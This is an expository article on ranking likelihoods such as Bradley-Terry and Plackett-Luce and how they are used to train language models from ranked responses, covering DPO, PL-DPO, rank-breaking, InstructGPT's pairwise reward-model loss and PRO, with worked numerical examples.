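# Plackett-Luce and other ranking likelihoods for aligning language models from ranked responses

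## From ranked responses to a probability

A ranking likelihood is a formula that calculates the probability of an ordering of several items from a numerical score for each item. Psychologists and statisticians developed the main ones in the twentieth century to study perception, consumer choices and votes. Developers of large language models now use the same formulas in preference training, which adjusts a model to produce more of the responses that people, or software used in their place, judge to be better.

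Each training example for this stage starts with a prompt and a candidate list, the K responses to that prompt that a judge ranks together. Researchers designed the most common training methods for K = 2, where the judge picks a winner. Ranking a longer list gives more information than picking one winner, and the developer must decide how to turn that ranking into a training signal.

### Where the rankings come from

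Some rankings come from a human annotator who reads several responses to the same prompt and puts them in order. Others come from a judge model, a language model that compares responses according to written criteria. The cheapest method is to score each response separately with a reward model, a network trained on preferences to produce numerical scores, and then sort the responses by score.

Even work that became known for using pairs contained ranked lists. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) to sample four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, then scored them with a sentiment classifier. They made six pairs from each set of four, 150,000 in all. This is all-pairs splitting, which replaces a ranking of K responses with its K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons.

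Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that many newer preference datasets come as lists from the start. Lists also arise during training, when the current model generates K responses and a reward model ranks them. Wu and colleagues give several reasons why a recorded ranking may be unreliable even for a fixed prompt and list: inconsistent annotators, near-ties between responses, tied or coarse feedback, and reward-model error. Sorted reward scores need particular care, because sorting puts two responses in strict order even if their scores differ only in the third decimal place.

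### Two responses: the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x have scores s₁ and s₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.731, and a lead of two points gives 0.881. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate players from tournament results. Elo chess ratings use the same formula with a different scale.

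Developers use this likelihood in two ways. The older use is to train a reward model. The scores are then the outputs r(x, y) of a network, typically the language model itself with an extra layer that produces a single number. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a recorded comparison and y_l the loser. With the reward model in place, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to maximise

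$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, usually called the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

The other use trains the language model on the preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues called their version direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above has a closed form,

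$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, one takes the probability that the reference policy gives to each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

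$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses in a comparison share their prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs once in each of their scores, and it drops out when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. What is left of the score is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference policy's probability of the response. Putting the implicit reward in place of r in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

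$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l), \qquad q_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

where q_l is the same ratio for the loser y_l, and θ stands for the trained model's parameters. The two ratios contain four probabilities, and a language model can compute all of them for a given text, so training becomes an ordinary classification problem.

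The meaning of these scores depends on β. At 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, a one-point lead in implicit reward means that the ratio of new to old probability is about 22,000 times as large for the winner as for the loser. Small shifts at each token (the word fragments a language model generates one by one) are enough to produce this difference, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

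The implicit reward can express every preference that a free-standing reward model can, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues proved that reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, and that each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward. Their proof covers Plackett-Luce rankings of any length as well as pairs.

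### Longer lists: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model rests on an idea about choice, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in 1959. Let C be a set of options and S a smaller set inside it. Luce's choice axiom is the condition

$$P_C(i) = P_S(i) \times P_C(S)$$

for every option i in S. The probability of choosing i from the full set equals the probability that the choice falls somewhere in S, times the probability of choosing i when S is all there is. It follows that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a judge picks A three times as often as B, then adding C to the list may draw choices away from both, but A still gets three times as many as B. Whether real judges behave like this is open to dispute.

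The axiom has a strong consequence. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's theorem that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option i has a positive number vᵢ such that

$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

These numbers are unique up to a common factor. If we write vᵢ = exp(sᵢ), the sᵢ are scores like those used above, unique up to a common additive constant, and the formula becomes the softmax function.

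The choice axiom covers single choices. It yields the Plackett-Luce family of ranking models only when combined with a second assumption, Luce's ranking postulate (Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, 2020, *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*). *On L-decomposability of random orderings* (Csiszár, 2009) describes this postulate as a process in which a judge builds the ordering in steps, picking the best remaining option at each step. The probability of a pick may depend on which options remain, but not on the order in which the judge removed the others.

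Csiszár's count of free parameters roughly shows how much each assumption simplifies the model. Four responses have 24 possible orderings, so an unrestricted distribution over them has 23 free parameters. The ranking postulate alone reduces this to 17. Adding the choice axiom leaves three, because the four scores are defined only up to an arbitrary constant. The choice axiom therefore accounts for most of the simplification and most of the risk of being wrong about the judge.

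The statistician Robin Plackett derived the same model in a different way. In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), he defined distributions over the orderings of r objects, with up to r! − 1 parameters, and applied them to election votes, among other data. According to the documentation of the PlackettLuce statistical software package, the model has a double name because of this second derivation.

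Putting the two assumptions together gives the formula. Let τ(1) be the index of the best response, τ(2) that of the next, and so on down to τ(K). Then

$$P(y_{\tau(1)} \succ y_{\tau(2)} \succ \dots \succ y_{\tau(K)} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}$$

Each factor corresponds to one stage. At stage 1 the judge chooses among all K responses, at stage 2 among the remaining K − 1, and so on, with the denominator losing one term each time. At the last stage only one response remains and the factor is 1, which is why some authors end the product at K − 1. Ending it after k factors gives the probability of a top-k ranking, which orders only the best k responses and leaves the rest unordered below them. The formula does not allow ties, although the PlackettLuce package implements an extension that does.

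With K = 2, the product reduces to e^{s₁}/(e^{s₁} + e^{s₂}), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Like Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce can be used to train either a reward model or the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents it as a way to train reward models and as a natural fit for reinforcement-learning methods that generate and rank a group of responses for each prompt. Using the implicit reward as the score trains the language model directly, a method known as PL-DPO. This works because Z(x) contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator at each stage, so it cancels.

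### An example with three responses

If responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The judge picks A first with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665, and then picks B from the remaining two with probability 2.718/3.718, or 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The probabilities of the other five orderings are calculated the same way.

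| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

Even with scores a full point apart, the judge ranks the responses in order of score slightly less than half the time. The training loss for an observed ranking is minus the natural log of its probability, so the loss is 0.72 for A, B, C and 3.72 for the reverse. In the table, the probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 0.731, the Bradley-Terry probability for a one-point lead. The other pairs also match Bradley-Terry.

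### The same model as noisy sorting

We can also get these probabilities without a sequence of choices. If we add an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution (called the double exponential in older papers) to each score and sort the results from highest to lowest, the order follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. The Gumbel distribution has the cumulative distribution function exp(−e^{−x}) and a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is somewhat larger than the gap between neighbouring scores in the example.

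Yellott gives the proof for single choices and credits it to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. A Gumbel variable is minus the log of an exponential waiting time. So if each response i has a clock that rings after an exponential waiting time with rate e^{sᵢ}, the response with the highest noisy score is the one whose clock rings first. Each clock rings first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's formula. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after the first clock rings, the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started, with the same rates. Applying the formula to them gives the next factor of the product. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, treats full rankings and derives the same correspondence from Luce's two assumptions.

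Under the noise interpretation, moving from pairs to lists adds an assumption about the noise. Yellott found that the Gumbel distribution is not the only noise that reproduces Bradley-Terry for comparisons of two options, but that it is the only one once the experiment also includes choices among three. A judge whose pairwise decisions fit Bradley-Terry perfectly may still order three responses in a way that Plackett-Luce does not predict, and no amount of pairwise data would reveal the mismatch.

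The probabilities also depend on whether the ranking is built from the best response down or from the worst up, because the Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail towards high values. In the example, suppose the judge first picks out the worst response, with the signs of all scores reversed, and then the worse of the remaining two. The ranking A, B, C keeps its probability of 0.486 because the scores are evenly spaced, but A, C, B rises from 0.179 to 0.216 and B, A, C falls from 0.216 to 0.179. Yellott reports from a computer search that such a difference never exceeds 0.05 for three alternatives, which is too small to notice in most experiments. Both directions can follow Luce's assumptions and always agree only if all orderings are equally likely. Work on language models uses the best-first version.

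### Measures of success

Whatever likelihood developers fit, they usually test the resulting language model by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a fixed opponent. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used human preference pairs to train GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarise forum posts. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and human-written summaries as the opponent, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time, reached 57%.

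A win rate depends on the judge and the judge's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, and human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. This small change in wording reversed the result, so differences of a few points between training methods deserve caution, especially when they come from different papers. Individual judgements are also noisy. GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time.

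With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's bias towards length. Analysts fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the models being compared, the instruction and the difference in length between the two responses. They then report the win rate that the regression predicts for a length difference of zero. A method that gains mostly by making responses longer will do much better on the plain win rate than on the corrected one.

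Two other measures compare rankings with each other, for instance the order that a reward model gives to a list and the order that annotators gave. Kendall's tau counts pairs. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs, so that it runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Against the order A, B, C, the ranking A, C, B has two pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of 0.33. The Spearman correlation uses positions instead:

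$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of response i. It has the same range, and because it squares the differences, a response that moves far counts for more. The ranking A, C, B has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with A, B, C, while C, A, B, where C has jumped from last place to first, has −0.5 and a tau of −0.33. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping A and B costs exactly as much as swapping B and C, even if a user only ever sees the best response.

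### Four views on what to do with a ranking

Some researchers split each ranking into pairs and fit Bradley-Terry, and others fit the whole order with Plackett-Luce. A third group uses a different likelihood, such as the Mallows model, in which rankings grow less likely the further they are from a central ranking. A fourth group drops the likelihood and optimises a ranking metric or a divergence (a measure of distance between probability distributions), as *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) does. These groups disagree about how much information a ranking holds beyond its pairs, how each loss distributes its gradient over the list, how much harm a wrong ranking does, how much extra work long lists require, and which objective produces the better model from the same data.

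## The case for splitting rankings into pairs

Developers who split rankings into pairs see a ranked list mainly as a quick way to collect comparisons. They want a score whose differences predict which of two responses a person will prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model already gives that probability. Ranking several responses at once saves labour because the labeler reads each response once and the developer still gets a preference for every pair.

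### How InstructGPT used ranked lists

OpenAI split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They rated each response from one to seven, then put the responses in order, and OpenAI encouraged them to mark ties where two seemed equally good. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced about ten times as many pairs.

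When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, their six-billion-parameter reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a list of K appears in K − 1 pairs, so with a list of nine, the model could receive eight separate updates from the same response before the pass was over. They had found that reward models quickly overfit when they go through the data more than once, and shuffling caused similar repetition within the first pass.

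Their remedy was to keep all the pairs of a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The model reads each response once, gives it a score, and uses the K scores to compute every difference. All the pairs then contribute to the same update. The loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

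where D is the set of human comparisons and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs in a list of K. Dividing by it gives every ranking the same total weight, so a list of nine responses does not count six times as much as a list of four.

The change also reduced computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that a list of nine responses needs nine forward passes (runs of the network over a text) instead of 36. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, excluding ties. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly.

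The experiment kept the loss for each pair the same and changed only how the updates were grouped. It is good evidence that pairs from one ranking should be kept together in training. But it compared two ways of feeding pairs to a model, so it doesn't show whether a likelihood for the whole ranking would have worked better.

### Pairs as a composite likelihood

Adding the log losses of several pairs is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which gives the correct joint probability only if the pairs are independent. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

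In the earlier example, where A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the three pair probabilities (0.731, 0.731 and 0.881) multiply to 0.471, close to the 0.486 that Plackett-Luce gives to the ranking A, B, C. But over all six rankings, these products sum to only about 0.873. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles that match no ranking: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Each cycle has a probability of 0.064.

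Statisticians call an objective of this kind a composite likelihood. They use it where the full likelihood is hard to handle, in fields from geostatistics to studies that follow the same people over time, which Varin, Reid and Firth (2011), in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, survey. The general recipe, as Reid (2012), in *Composite Likelihood*, sets it out, is to choose a set of simple events and add up the logs of their probabilities, each with a weight. For one ranking τ, the events are the outcomes of its pairs:

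$$c\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, \log \sigma\big(s_{\tau(i)} - s_{\tau(j)}\big)$$

InstructGPT's loss sets every weight to $1/\binom{K}{2}$. Each term is a proper log-probability, but the sum is not the log-probability of any ranking. The number of pairs therefore overstates the amount of data. Error bars computed as if 36 pairs from one list were 36 separate judgements will be too narrow.

### Why the scores still come out right

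If judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, ignoring the dependence between pairs does not push the estimated scores away from the true ones. Pairs from a Plackett-Luce ranking follow Bradley-Terry with the same scores, so each term of the composite log-likelihood is highest, on average, at the true difference between its two scores. The true scores therefore maximize the average of every term. They also maximize the average of the sum, because it equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

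Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that the pairwise model closest to a Plackett-Luce distribution has the same scores as that distribution, as long as the comparisons link all the items together. They also prove that the estimated scores converge to the true ones as the number of items grows, provided the comparisons connect the items densely enough. The full likelihood still uses the same rankings more efficiently.

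Their analysis also shows what the pairwise fit does with a ranking. A response's rank is one plus the number of responses that beat it, so the derivative of the equally weighted sum with respect to its score simplifies to

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,] - \sigma(s_i - s_j)\Big) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{rank}_i] - \mathrm{rank}_i$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The fit is at its best when every item's average predicted rank equals its average observed rank. In the example, the pair probabilities predict average ranks of 1.39, 2.00 and 2.61 for A, B and C. Averaging over the six Plackett-Luce rankings gives the same three numbers.

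Han and Xu study items that each have a free score and appear in many rankings. But in reward model training, most responses appear only once, and the model has to generalise from one prompt to another. The argument about individual terms still holds, because for any two responses to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest on average at the true difference in scores. The network must be flexible enough to express those scores, as it would with any other loss.

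Splitting also assumes less than Plackett-Luce does. It requires only that the pairs follow Bradley-Terry, regardless of how judges order three or more responses. The usual Plackett-Luce likelihood is slightly wrong for judges who build their rankings from the worst response up, but their pairs still follow Bradley-Terry with the same scores. All-pairs splitting therefore recovers those scores for best-first judges, worst-first judges or a mixture.

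### Choosing which pairs to keep

A developer may not want or have all the pairs. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced a general approach called breaking, and later rank-breaking. The analyst chooses certain pairs of positions, such as first and second, and extracts from each ranking only the comparisons between items in those positions. The choice is consistent if the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows without limit.

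At stage k of the Plackett-Luce model, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes the odds that the judge picks A over B depend only on their two scores. Comparing the response in position k with every response below it therefore gives unbiased evidence about the scores. Comparing it with only some of them does not, because which responses end up in those lower positions depends on the judge's later picks. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, proved that a breaking is consistent for Plackett-Luce if and only if every position it compares with any lower position is compared with all lower positions.

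Both papers estimate the scores by solving a set of moment equations. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) extends the result to composite likelihoods, the kind of objective that Bradley-Terry training uses. It also allows each position to have its own weight, as long as that weight applies to all the position's comparisons with lower positions. A developer who cares most about the top of the list could therefore count the comparisons with the best response twice without biasing the scores.

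A calculation with the three-response example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that judges rank A, B and C an unlimited number of times according to Plackett-Luce, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Fitting Bradley-Terry to different selections of pairs, with C fixed at 0, gives these scores:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best against each of the others | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
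| Worst against each of the others | 2.58 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Neighbours only (first–second, second–third) | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Best against worst only | 3.00 | 1.19 | 0 |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs shrinks the estimated gaps between scores, even though the remaining comparisons follow from those pairs. A and C are neighbours only in rankings where B does not fall between them, and A beats C less often in those rankings (81% of the time) than overall (88%). Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2013 that neighbouring pairs give the right scores only when all the true scores are equal.

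Partial rankings cause the same problem less visibly, because the selection happens before the developer sees the data. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn against the common practice of extracting every comparison in a partial ranking and weighting them all equally. For some kinds of partial ranking, the resulting error never falls to zero, however much data the analyst collects.

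Their solution uses separators. A separator is an item known to be better or worse than every other item, and better than at least one. The safe comparisons are those between a separator and the items below it, provided that all of one separator's comparisons get equal weight. In one of their examples, a judge ranks a first, b above c, all of b, c and d above e, and e above f. The position of d relative to b and c is unknown. This partial ranking contains 13 comparisons, but only a and e are separators, so only six comparisons are safe: a against the five others, and e against f. The method discards the rest, including the judge's verdict that b beats c.

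For language-model data, a top-k ranking is therefore safe to split, because each of its k ordered responses is a separator if anything lies below it. A judge who names only the best response also provides safe pairs, but one who names only the worst does not, as the third row of the table shows. A judge who sorts four responses into two good ones and two bad ones also provides no safe pairs, because that partial ranking has no separator, although it appears to contain four clear comparisons.

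### Keeping only the best and the worst

Developers who use DPO often sample several responses, rank them or score them with a reward model, and train on a single pair, with the top response as the winner and the bottom one as the loser. This takes less compute because the training run processes two responses per prompt instead of K. The labels are also more accurate. In the example, the top and bottom responses are in the right order 88% of the time, compared with 78% for a pair drawn at random from the ranking.

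But by keeping only the best and worst responses, the developer discards five of the six pairs from a list of four, and 35 of the 36 from a list of nine. Training then omits every response ranked in between and all the close comparisons that involve it.

Best-versus-worst selection also distorts the scores. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2014 that estimates based only on the first and last positions are not consistent for Plackett-Luce or for a broad class of similar models with other noise distributions. Their paper does not discuss language models, but this selection method keeps only those two positions. In the last row of the table, the gap between A and C grows from 2 to 3, and B moves from halfway between them to about 40% of the way from C to A. A developer using DPO could offset an even stretch of all the scores by raising β, but changing β would not return B to the middle.

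This bias arises when a noisy judge produces the rankings. A reward model with fixed scores always sorts the same responses into the same order, so there are no choice probabilities to distort. The remaining problems are the loss of the other responses and any errors in the reward model.

### Existing tools and irregular data

Much of the appeal of pairs is practical. Standard software for reward models and DPO expects records with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A ranked list split into such records can be used in the same training run as a dataset with at most two responses per prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) still describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as relying on pairwise preferences.

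Mixing rankings with single comparisons does require choosing how to weight them. InstructGPT's factor makes a ranking of nine responses count as much as one ordinary comparison, which is too little given the labeling effort. Without the factor, the ranking counts as 36 comparisons, which is too much because the preferences largely follow from one another. The Bradley-Terry model does not determine the right weight between these limits.

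Splitting rankings into pairs makes missing comparisons simple to handle, because a pair that nobody judged adds no term to the loss. The full likelihood of an irregular partial ranking is a sum over every complete ordering that agrees with it. Khetan and Oh's example has only three such orderings, since d can go before, between or after b and c. If a judge reports only which item came in position p, however, the number of terms grows with (p − 1)!, the number of ways to arrange the items above it. Top-k rankings avoid this sum because the Plackett-Luce product can stop after k factors. The advantage of pairs is therefore largest for irregular data, which is also where the separator rule matters most.

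Ties are as easy to deal with, since the developer can drop them, as OpenAI did, but dropping them makes labelers look more decisive than they are. Suppose that the true gap between two responses is one point, and that labelers call a tie whenever their noisy impressions of the two differ by less than one point. Among the remaining comparisons, the better response wins 81% of the time instead of 73%, and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the gap at 1.43 points.

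Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated on smaller parts of a ranking, such as pairs, and still be miscalibrated on the full order, even if it is a Plackett-Luce or Mallows model. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of actual outcomes. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to predict complete rankings, but it matters less to a developer who needs only a score for each response. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage, for example, used the reward model's scores and did not use the probability of an ordering.

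## The case for fitting the whole ranking with Plackett-Luce

A judge who ranks nine responses produces one observation, the order, from which all 36 pairwise comparisons are derived. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, chooses the scores that make the observed data most probable. Researchers who fit the whole ranking apply this rule directly by maximising the probability of the order, which they usually calculate with Plackett-Luce.

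Each factor of the Plackett-Luce product is the probability of one pick given all the picks before it, so the factors multiply to the exact joint probability of the order. Multiplying the pair probabilities does not give this joint probability. If judges follow the model, maximum likelihood theory implies that the estimated scores approach the true ones as data accumulate, and that with enough data no other regular estimator is more precise.

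The Plackett-Luce likelihood also determines how much each ranking counts in the loss, whereas splitting rankings into pairs leaves that choice to the developer. If a network gives nine responses equal scores, all 362,880 orderings are equally likely and the loss is log 9!, or 12.8. A single comparison between equal scores has a loss of 0.69, so the ranking starts with about 18 times the loss of one comparison. With InstructGPT's weighting the ratio is 1, and with the 36 pairs left unweighted it is 36.

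These advantages depend on Plackett-Luce's stronger assumptions: judges must obey the choice axiom over the whole list and build their rankings from the top.

### From search engines to language models

In search, learning to rank means training a function to score documents for a query so that the most relevant ones come first. Many methods in 2007 trained on pairs of documents. That year, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) proposed ListNet in *Learning to Rank*, which compares whole lists.

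The training data for search usually consisted of a relevance grade for each document, with no single observed order. ListNet turns both the grades and the network's scores into Plackett-Luce distributions, then lowers the cross-entropy between the two. Since n documents have n! orderings, Cao and colleagues used only the distribution over which document comes first:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ListNet}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}\, \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

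where gᵢ is the grade of document i and sᵢ its score. The target probabilities depend on the grading scale. Doubling grades of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the target for the best document from 0.665 to 0.867. A developer who has only an order has no grades to put into the formula.

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) replaced the target distribution with a correct ranking. Its loss, ListMLE, is the negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability of that ranking. The loss is convex in the scores, and computing it takes time proportional to the length of the list, because a program can build all the denominators as running sums from the bottom up.

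PL-DPO is ListMLE with a different source of scores. In search, a separate network scores documents that already exist. In PL-DPO, the score of a response depends on the language model's own probability of writing it, so raising the score also makes the model more likely to produce that response. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, point out that the standard search losses also lack a term that keeps the model close to a reference policy.

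### Putting the implicit reward into the product

Rafailov and colleagues derived PL-DPO in an appendix, although they ran their experiments on pairs. The derivation starts from the reward as DPO rewrites it, β log q + β log Z(x), where q is the ratio between the trained model's and the reference policy's probability of a response. Exponentiating turns this sum into the product $Z(x)^{\beta} q^{\beta}$. At stage k of the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of the judge's pick is then

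$$\frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(j)})}} = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\, q_{\tau(k)}^{\beta}}{Z(x)^{\beta} \sum_{j=k}^{K} q_{\tau(j)}^{\beta}} = \frac{q_{\tau(k)}^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} q_{\tau(j)}^{\beta}}$$

All the responses answer the same prompt, so every term of the denominator contains the same factor $Z(x)^{\beta}$, which comes out of the sum and cancels. At later stages the sum has fewer terms, but each of them still has that factor. The cancellation would fail only if a list mixed responses to different prompts. Multiplying the stages and taking minus the log gives the loss:

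$$\ell_{\mathrm{PL\text{-}DPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{q_{\tau(k)}^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} q_{\tau(j)}^{\beta}}$$

Each of the K − 1 terms is the loss of a softmax classifier. The first classifier has K classes, one for each response, and the correct class is the response the judge ranked first. The next classifier omits that response, so it has K − 1 classes. The last one has two classes, and its loss is the DPO loss for the bottom two responses.

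For example, a judge might rank four responses whose log-ratios log q, from best to worst, are 12, 5, 8 and −5. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5.

| Stage | Reward of the correct choice | Rewards of the alternatives | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5, 0.8, −0.5 | 0.426 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.368 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.786 | 0.241 |

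The total loss is 2.095. Stage 2 contributes the most because the model scores the third-ranked response above the second-ranked one. Before training, the model is identical to the reference policy, so all four rewards are zero. The stage probabilities are then 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the loss is log 24, or 3.178.

Rewriting the loss makes the difference from all-pairs splitting visible. A stage of PL-DPO, on the left, and the sum of the DPO losses for the same comparisons, on the right, are

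$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j>k} \big(q_{\tau(j)}/q_{\tau(k)}\big)^{\beta}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j>k} \log\Big(1 + \big(q_{\tau(j)}/q_{\tau(k)}\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

Both formulas contain the same ratios, but Plackett-Luce adds them up inside the logarithm. Its loss is therefore never larger than the other, and it distributes its gradient over the list differently. Neither formula requires the responses to be text. Diffusion-LPO, presented at ICLR 2026, applies the Plackett-Luce loss to image-generating models.

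### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, derived almost the same loss in a different way. Their method, PRO, starts with the Bradley-Terry loss for the best response against one other. They added the rest of the list as further alternatives, as in InfoNCE, a loss that trains a network to pick one correct example out of many. This version ignores the order of the losing responses, so they removed the best response, contrasted the next one with everything below it, and repeated this until one response remained. They then noticed that the result looked like the Plackett-Luce model.

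PRO differs from PL-DPO in its score, which is the average log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Without the division, long responses would score lower simply because they contain more tokens. The division also makes the scores less sensitive to changes in the model. For a response of 100 tokens, it has the same effect as a β of 0.01, a tenth of the DPO default.

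The score contains no reference policy, so PRO needs another way to keep the model's writing fluent. Song and colleagues added a supervised term that trains the model to imitate the best response:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s(x,\,y_{\tau(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s(x,\,y_{\tau(j)})}} \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\tau(1)} \mid x)$$

The weight λ on the supervised term is 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five. It therefore grows faster than the number of stages as lists get longer.

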